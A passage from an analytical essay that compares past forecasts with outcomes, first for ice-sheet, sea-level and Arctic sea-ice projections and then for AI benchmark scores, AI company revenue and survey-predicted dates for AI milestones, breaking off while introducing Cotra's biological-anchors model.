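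Brysse and colleagues illustrate the penalty for a false alarm with a case from 1992, when NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was too warm for one to form. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Two ozone scientists told Brysse and colleagues that later climate reports had played down the worse possibilities. One of them, Jonathan Shanklin, thought that scientists' best guesses for many outcomes had been worse than the published ones.

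Earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations have been cited as evidence of a wider pattern of underestimation. The 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking faster than in any of the models used for the 2007 report.

This argument faces several objections. The comparisons cover few quantities, and some use largely the same data, so they are far from independent. One comparison covers carbon dioxide emissions, which depend on economies more than on the caution of climate scientists. The record is also mixed, since the 1990 report's projections of both temperature and sea level were too high and later temperature projections were about right.

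A bigger difficulty is that a forecast can be too low even when the forecasters were not timid. Several scientists who wrote the 2007 report told interviewers that leaving out the acceleration was the best judgement they could make with the information they had. Brysse and colleagues themselves concede that projections may lag behind changes in a nonlinear climate for reasons unrelated to scientific culture.

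A better test is to compare what experts publish as a group with what they say privately. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a median ice-sheet contribution of 19 centimetres by 2100 for its highest-emissions scenario. The experts Bamber and Aspinall questioned in 2012 gave 29 centimetres for somewhat less warming. This supports Brysse and colleagues' suggestion that caution is stronger in groups that must agree on a text. However, the two groups were made up of different people, and the private estimate may prove less accurate.

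### Forecasts that ran too fast

In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard included the breakup of floating ice and the collapse of ice cliffs in a model of the whole Antarctic ice sheet. With high emissions, Antarctica alone raised sea level by an average of 64 centimetres by 2100 in one set of simulations and 105 centimetres in another. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* lists these results alongside other studies whose medians were between 2 and 12 centimetres. Bamber and colleagues note that Kopp and colleagues used the new Antarctic figures to project a total sea-level rise of 1.5 metres, compared with 0.7 metres in the IPCC's 2013 report.

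For the first set, DeConto and Pollard kept the versions of their model that melted enough Antarctic ice to raise sea level by 5–15 metres in a warm period about three million years ago. For the second, they required 10–20 metres. Sea level in that period is uncertain, and the choice of range shifted the forecast for 2100 by 41 centimetres.

About 125,000 years ago, the world was only 0.5–1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, but the sea was probably several metres higher than now, according to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025). This is a reason to worry about how much ice could eventually melt, but it is little help in estimating how much could melt in 80 years.

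Later work lowered the estimates. Edwards and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the model's results and found that the model could reproduce past sea levels and recent ice losses without cliff collapse. With cliff collapse left out, the 95th percentile for sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2100 stayed below 43 centimetres. In 2021 DeConto, Pollard and colleagues published a revised model that gave about a third of a metre under high emissions. In 2024 Morlighem and colleagues used three computer models to remove the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier, one of the most exposed in West Antarctica, and found no runaway cliff collapse there this century.

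This doesn't rule out the kind of cliff collapse that DeConto and Pollard proposed. In its 2021 report, the IPCC separated the processes it could model from those it could not. Its main projections give a median Antarctic contribution of 11 centimetres by 2100 under both low and fairly high emissions (*Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*). A separate dashed curve on the graph shows that total sea-level rise could reach about 1.6 metres under very high emissions if the poorly understood processes set in. The curve makes the omission from the main projections easier to notice than it was in the 2007 table, where it was disclosed in a heading.

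Forecasts of Arctic sea ice failed sooner. In this feedback, melting ice exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight, warms, and melts more ice. After a record low in 2007, the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski projected that summer ice would disappear by 2013, and said even this might be too conservative. After another record low in 2012, the polar researcher Peter Wadhams expected it to be gone by 2015 or 2016. In September 2016, about 4 million square kilometres of ice remained, more than in 2012.

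The forecasters had extrapolated a steep decline in Arctic sea ice that was partly due to natural variability. They also gave too little weight to an opposing feedback, in which thin ice thickens faster in winter because heat escapes from the sea through it more easily. England and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant decline in September ice over the two decades up to 2024. The record low set in 2012 still stood in 2025.

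This weakens one of Brysse and colleagues' best examples. They were writing just after the 2012 record, when the models looked far too slow. The decline then paused, so the same comparison ten years later would have made the models look much more accurate. The long-term loss has not ended, however. ICCI's *Cryosphere Capsules* (2026) reports record-low *winter* ice in both 2025 and 2026.

### What has to wait until 2100

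Most of the ice-sheet projections described here are for 2100, including both expert surveys, the cliff-collapse models and the IPCC's dashed curve. Nobody can score them until late this century, and even then a single outcome can't show whether a 5% chance of 178 centimetres was the right probability.

The experts in the 2019 survey also made forecasts for 2050, which can be tested sooner. For 2 °C of warming, their median was 10 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets since 2000, with a likely range of 5 to 18. By 2020 the ice sheets had added only about 2.1 centimetres, even counting losses since 1992. To reach 10 by 2050, they would have to add at least 2.6 millimetres a year, more than twice the rate of 2007–2017. If they continue at the 2007–2017 rate, the total will be less than 6 centimetres, and the experts who thought the IPCC too cautious will have forecast too fast a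 rise.

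## How forecasts of AI benchmark scores and revenue turned out

Forecasts about AI often come due within a year or two, whereas most ice-sheet projections can't be scored before 2100. Many AI forecasts concern *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks used to test AI systems. Most benchmark forecasts made in contests and surveys since 2021 were too low, a few of them by very large margins. The most accurate group of forecasters came close on benchmark scores for 2025 but predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

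### Why percentage scores mislead

Suppose a benchmark has a few easy tasks, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. If an AI system improves at a constant rate, its score will follow an S-curve. The score will rise slowly while the system can solve only the easy tasks, quickly as it starts to solve the medium ones, and slowly again when only the hardest are left.

Log-odds straighten the curve. For a score s, written as a fraction,

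log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% is two percentage points, like the first, but adds only 0.20. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives this mismatch as one of two reasons why Todd's early forecasts were too slow.

The table follows a system that gains one unit of log-odds every six months.

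| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% | 89% |

At month 6, a forecaster who expects the score to keep rising by its latest half-year gain of about 3 points will predict 15% for month 24, but the score reaches 53%. At month 30, the same method predicts 98% for month 36, which is too high. Assuming constant percentage-point gains therefore makes forecasts too slow early in a benchmark's life and too fast near its end.

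Log-odds also avoid log error's weakness near a ceiling, so a benchmark's pace ratio can be the actual gain in log-odds divided by the predicted gain. The method assumes that a perfect score is possible. If the answer key is wrong for some questions, progress will seem to stall before 100%.

Two newer measures have no fixed ceiling. The first is the *time horizon*, which the evaluation organisation METR estimates from tasks it has also timed people doing. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra. METR therefore expects the model to complete about half of the programming tasks that take a human expert who is new to the project roughly that long. An 80% time horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

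The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining dozens of benchmarks into one score. Models that have nearly solved one benchmark can still differ on harder ones. In January the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. The units are abstract, but Cotra worked out that a score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

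### A contest that began in 2021

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, and forecasters had to give a full probability distribution.

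Two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. According to Planned Obsolescence, MATH contains problems from competitions for strong high-school mathematicians, and the computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering subjects from high school to professional level. The other two benchmarks tested whether systems could understand videos and whether they could recognise images altered to fool them.

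*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports the first results. Forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. They expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached about 68%. In log-odds, the pace ratios (actual gain divided by forecast gain) were 3.9 for MATH and 1.9 for MMLU, and both outcomes lay in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Video understanding improved somewhat faster than predicted, while resistance to altered images improved more slowly than predicted.

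The error in the MATH forecast depended heavily on the deadline. A single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its results came out on the day the forecasts fell due. With a deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Still, the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, which was about three years too late.

Hypermind's software did not cause the MATH error either. The software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and the forecaster Eli Lifland thought this might have affected the MMLU forecast. For MATH, he said that 50.3% would very probably have exceeded the forecast's 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using software without such a limit. Minerva's 2022 score was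 around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt, who had thought the contest's forecasts for MATH too aggressive, registered new forecasts for MATH and MMLU in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores a year later were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters predicted MATH well this time but again put MMLU far too low. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

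Two questions are too few to rank forecasters reliably, but they show that some people could forecast AI accurately within a year of a large miss. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement, and most of them happened. He left out that developers would also train larger models on more data.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that produced the overoptimistic forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture also asked about AI. It ran from June to October 2022, and about half of its participants were superforecasters and half were experts from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions within their own group of superforecasters or experts. Finally, the organisers merged groups of both kinds,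 and participants debated and revised their forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

By mid-2025, four questions about AI progress had answers. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's calculation of the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests reading comprehension of long texts.

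| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models helped with all four questions, so the outcomes are closely related. The assumption most forgiving to the forecasters is that the outcomes always occur together. The probability of all four is then that of the least likely one, which is 1 in 43 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 12 by the experts'. If the questions were unrelated, the probabilities would be about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 500. The evidence against the superforecasters is fairly strong even on the most forgiving assumption, while the experts could plausibly have been unlucky.

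Some superforecasters had missed the news that Minerva had reached 50.3% on MATH around the time they were answering the first stage. In that stage, they put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%. They raised their forecasts after the discussions. Steinhardt thinks they may have run out of time in the first stage, and that the experts may have done better then only because they had heard of Minerva.

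Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness on AI was not general. Individual forecasters failed to beat the method of extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat that method. Extending the trend might not have worked for MATH, because the record score had hardly risen in the year before Minerva.

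The tournament's participants also expected less investment in AI. Spending on computing power is part of AI's feedback loop, because better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for larger models. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the participants' assumptions about spending on training with Epoch's.

| | Spending at the start | Growth a year | Level after eight years |
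|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million | 6.4–11% | $57–81 million |
| Experts | $60 million | 5.7–19.5% | $93–250 million |
| Epoch | $60 million | 34–91.4% | $620 million–$10.8 billion |

(The last column is simple compounding of the other two.)

The tournament's experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. According to a reader who checked the tournament's full report, the experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and came down after discussion. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that she expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

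This is a stronger form of the trend damping that Armstrong recommended. The participants also expected AI training efficiency to grow more slowly than Epoch expected. Because they assumed that both money and training efficiency would grow slowly, they could forecast low benchmark scores without misreading any curve.

### A survey that got 2025 nearly right

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people answered. It recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. About three-quarters of the participants said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

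The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025. RE-Bench tests research engineering, and a score of 1 means matching the reference solution by human experts. The pace ratios use log-odds for percentages, ordinary differences for RE-Bench and logarithms for revenue.

| Question | Level at the start | Forecast | Outcome | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
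| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.48 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.5 |

The geometric mean of the five benchmark ratios is 1.07, which is no evidence that the forecasts were too slow. About a third of the participants also gave 80% intervals. On average these contained 81% of the benchmark outcomes, so by this measure these participants were almost perfectly calibrated.

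The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because earlier forecasts that were too low offset later ones that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it had raised the benchmark record from 2% to about 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 participants who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after it. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median of the later ones was about 10% above it. The later forecasters may have overshot because they started from OpenAI's figure, which was too high. Epoch's own tests were used to resolve the question, and the best score o3 got in them was 18.7%.

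The participants' written reasons help explain two of the other misses. Many expected SWE-bench Verified scores to approach 90% because AI companies work hard on the benchmark and scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. On Cybench, some thought the tasks looked difficult and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

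OSWorld is harder to interpret because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench outcome is based on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and models newer than the one tested might have scored higher.

The error on revenue was larger. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it responds quickly to growth. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $22 billion, so the out-of-date baseline accounts for roughly half of the log error. Participants also underestimated growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in the year. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome.

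Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion, but overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. People often say that forecasters make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating practical value.

Participants overestimated public worry about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% probability to OpenAI raising its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

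AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January, but the questions run until the end of the year. Cotra's own forecasts for 2026, published that month, can already be partly judged. Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by December was 24 hours, which by early March seemed "clearly too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra also expected the ECI to reach 169 by the end of the year, and Epoch's newsletter of 11 November put the record at 174. The ECI record had risen 20 points in ten months, against a forecast of 15 in nearly twelve, which gives a pace ratio of about 1.5.

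In August, Cotra also reviewed ten forecasts about concrete tasks and estimated that AI systems were reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than expected. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 mathematics olympiad, but none had organised a wedding. Cotra cautions that the tasks had to be easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

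In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that ask computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public for their predictions. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey in August and September 2025.

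Todd, a member of the panel, scored some of its forecasts in October 2026. The table combines Todd's results with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasts for the first two questions are Todd's own, which were higher than most panellists'. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
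|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

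Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was far too low. In log-odds, the gap between 32% and 94% is as large as the benchmark's rise from 2%, the record before o3, to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd did not expect 97% until 2030. About eight months before Todd made his forecast, the AI Digest participants had already forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

The time-horizon forecasts came from a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best published figure was 1.5 hours. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of December, which would require the time horizon to double about every seven months. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Almost all the growth the experts expected by December had appeared within three weeks. Part of this growth came from a testing backlog, because the published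 record only includes models METR has had time to test. Todd forecast 6 hours for the end of the year and in October considered this on track.

LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters but had not clearly passed them. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had extended a straight line through earlier scores and projected parity in late 2026. That projection will probably prove more accurate than the panel's medians, although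 matching superforecasters is easier than beating them.

The panel also gave low odds to an AI breakthrough in mathematics. It put the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030 at 20%, according to Bazir in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

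Todd found that some forecasts were not too slow. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. But even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

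The timing of Todd's review makes the panel look somewhat slower than it may have been. Because benchmark records can only rise, a forecast for December can be proved too low by October, but not too high. This bias matters little for FrontierMath, where the forecast missed by a wide margin. It matters more for revenue and time horizons, where forecasts that now look too high may or may not come true by the end of the year.

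### Where the errors came from

Todd's main explanation is that AI progress sped up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old rate and the new one. Suppose the new rate is twice the old one. A midpoint forecast then has a pace ratio of 1.33 if the faster trend continues and 0.67 if it ends. If both outcomes were equally likely, the midpoint was a reasonable forecast, even though the faster trend continued. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026, however many there are, all depend on this one change in pace.

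But forecasters should also have considered a third possibility, that progress would speed up again. Todd admits giving this too little weight. Cotra's ECI forecast is a good test because it was for 15 points in a year, almost exactly the recent trend, with no hedging towards the slower rate of earlier years. The index also doesn't have the distortions of a percentage score. The forecast was still too slow because growth accelerated. One year is not enough to show that the acceleration will continue, and the 2024 change in trend can't explain why forecasters were wrong in 2022.

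Misreading percentages can explain forecasts that were too low when scores were small, such as those for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. It may also have contributed to the forecasts that were too high for SWE-bench Verified, where scores started at 71.7%. But it can't explain why people underestimated revenue and time horizons, since neither has a ceiling.

Out-of-date information was a problem in nearly every contest. The superforecasters of 2022 had missed Minerva, the AI Digest survey gave an old revenue figure, and LEAP's experts started from a time horizon that METR was about to double. An outdated baseline matters most when growth is fast. If a quantity doubles every four months, starting from a figure that is four months old makes the forecast too low by half, even if the forecaster knows the growth rate exactly. The forecast then reaches any given level four months late, which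 is a third of the forecast period over one year but only about 3% over ten years. Errors in short-range forecasts therefore exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate long-run growth, unless they are corrected for the starting point.

Another possible explanation is that AI companies tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Scores would then rise faster than useful ability, and forecasters who underestimated the scores might have been right about the ability. Epoch notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are far tidier than real AI research, so a high score does not mean that AI can automate that research. But tuning doesn't explain the 2025 results well. Forecasters expected heavy tuning on SWE-bench Verified, yet it was the only benchmark in the survey where progress fell clearly short of the forecasts. Revenue, which companies can't raise by training on test questions, exceeded the forecasts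 by a wide margin. However, revenue can also grow without any gain in ability, as more customers discover what existing models can do.

Accuracy depended on who was forecasting. In 2022 the superforecasters predicted slower progress than the experts did, and in 2025 AI Digest's readers were more accurate on FrontierMath than most of LEAP's panellists. Among the AI Digest participants, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, though the difference was not statistically significant, so a belief in rapid progress is not enough to explain the group's accuracy. Part of the reason may be that AI newsletter readers who volunteer for a forecasting survey are more likely to know the latest scores. Steinhardt suggests that experts also do better when they write down formal forecasts, with some reward for accuracy,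 than in casual conversation.

Which group expects faster progress can also change. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did. But in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

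## How predicted dates for AI milestones compare with events

Some forecasts predict when AI will reach a milestone, for example that it will fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021. These are harder to check than forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed date, which can be checked on that date. Nobody knows how far off a milestone forecast is until a machine reaches the milestone, and even then people may disagree about whether it did.

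AI researchers have predicted some milestones too late and others too early. In December 2024, they expected AI to take about thirty years to solve one of the great open problems of mathematics, but it took less than two. In 2016, they expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it still had not done so by 2023.

### Why a young set of forecasts looks slow

Suppose a forecaster predicts that each of 100 milestones will take ten years. The forecasts are perfect medians, so half of the milestones will arrive sooner and half later. Suppose also that about two-thirds will arrive between year 5 and year 20. The table shows what a critic would find when checking the forecasts at different times.

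| Years since the forecast | Arrived early | Arrived late | Still missing | Median pace ratio of arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 96 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 84 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 34 | 16 | 1.15 |
| When all have arrived | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 |

After five years, the critic counts 16 milestones that arrived early and none that arrived late, and concludes that the forecast was much too slow. The milestones that will arrive late are among the 84 that haven't happened yet, so the critic can't yet count them as late.

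A fairer method is to look only at milestones whose predicted dates have passed and count how many arrived on time. If the predicted dates were good medians, about half of the milestones should have arrived by then.

### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. The 352 participants had all published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Each answered questions about only a few of the survey's 32 milestones.

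In 2023, the writer Scott Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table gives some of the median dates from the 2016 survey and its 2022 repeat. The outcomes are Alexander's judgements, except in the last row, where AI reached the milestone after he wrote the essay.

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
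| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |

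Alexander judged the 2016 dates "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than predicted and six later, while poker and the history essay had come when predicted. Only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

The forecasts look worse under the fairer method. Nine of the milestones had median dates up to 2022, and if those medians were well calibrated, about half of the nine should have arrived on time. Only poker did, while three others arrived within about a year after their dates and five had still not arrived in 2023. If the nine milestones were independent, well-calibrated medians would give one or no on-time arrivals only about 2% of the time. They are not independent, since three of the five missing milestones are video games, but the evidence still suggests that these near-term forecasts were too fast.

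All six milestones that arrived early had been predicted for 2026, and five of them involve language or code. The forecasts were "just right" only on average, because the researchers overestimated progress in games and household work and underestimated it in language.

The result of the comparison also depends on how the survey answers are analysed. Alexander put the median forecast for the history essay at 2023, but Grace and colleagues put it at 2026 because they fitted a smooth curve to each participant's answers and averaged the curves. By their estimate, AI reached this milestone three years early. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Deciding whether a milestone has been reached also requires judgement. Alexander marked speech transcription and building a 3D model from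 video as achieved in his table for 2016 but not in his table for 2022. Without those two, the number of milestones reached early falls from six to four.

### The 2022 survey

In 2022 Grace put the same questions to a mostly different group of researchers. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than this group expected. None could have come later than expected, because Alexander was grading in 2023 and the survey's earliest median date was 2024.

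Even so, the forecasts look poor. The researchers had given eight of the nine arrivals less than a 10% chance of coming so early. AI had already reached three of the nine before the survey began, and participants may have assumed that a question about an existing ability must mean something harder. But at least five of the other 29 milestones also arrived that early, when one would expect at most three to do so. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, achieved five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Because all five came from one product, they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

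Alexander suspects that many researchers give a number of years that signals how hard a task sounds, rather than forecasting a date. They may give the same number whenever someone asks. If something arrives in 2023, a person who always answers "six years" will be wrong by one year in 2016 and by five years in 2022. The data partly fit this idea. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical median date moved three years later. It would have stayed the same if the researchers had been predicting fixed dates without learning anything new, and moved six years later if they had been repeating the same wait. The researchers also poorly predicted the order in which AI would achieve the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

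### Dates for human-level AI

The surveys are best known for their predicted dates for AI that outperforms humans at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the years by which the combined forecasts gave such AI a 50% chance of existing.

| Survey | Participants | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Every occupation automatable |
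|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The definitions in the last two columns describe nearly the same thing, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Yet their dates are at least about 70 years apart in every survey. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that participants answered the occupation question after thinking about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated.

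Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. In 2023, some participants were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of mastering every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability by given years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Forecasts also differed by where researchers had studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected a wait of 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected 74. Citation counts and seniority did not predict the answers.

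A future pace ratio would be hard to interpret because it would depend partly on how the survey asked the question. Suppose machines master every task and occupation in 2035, 12 years after the 2023 survey. The ratio would be 1.4 for the participants who named a year, 2.8 for those who gave probabilities and almost 8 for those who answered about occupations.

### Mathematics

The question's wording can hardly explain the error on mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 round, published in 2026, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also lists the Riemann hypothesis among the famous problems resolved with AI. The predicted wait was 29 years and the actual wait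 was 21 months, so the pace ratio is about 17.

The early-arrival effect exaggerates this case, because if people notice a question two years after a survey, the event must have come quickly. But the effect is far too weak to explain the case. With the spread used in the table of 100 milestones, an event would arrive 17 times sooner than the median about once in 40,000 cases. To give that a 5% chance, the researchers would have needed a two-thirds range of about 5 to 160 years. Some may have been that unsure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that on the LEAP panel in 2025, one quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

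The error also went back to 2016, when the median forecast was that AI would take 50 years to prove publishable theorems. It took at most ten. By 2022 researchers had noticed some progress and brought the date forward by 29 years, to 2037, which was still at least 11 years too late. "Just right" is compatible with the forecast of 2054 because the verdict covers tasks that mostly seemed three to ten years away, where errors could go either way. Tasks that seemed many decades away left far more room for AI to succeed early than late.

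A few people came closer. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had surpassed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and extrapolated that they would surpass them at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that listeners took this for a joke. The forecast now looks conservative, though an extrapolation from two points could easily have been luck. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd attributes having been too slow partly to expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

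### Biological anchors

Other forecasters calculate a date from a model instead of asking people for one. In 2020 Cotra used this approach and estimated that AI would be able to transform the world economy around 2050. The method became known as *biological anchors* because Cotra estimated the computing needed to train such a system from biological comparisons, such as the computing a human brain does as a person grows up.

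The rest of the model is compound growth. Developers spend more each year, each dollar buys more computing, and better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing. The product of the three is called *effective compute*. Since the factors multiply, their doublings add up:

years to wait = log₂(gap) / (s + h + a)

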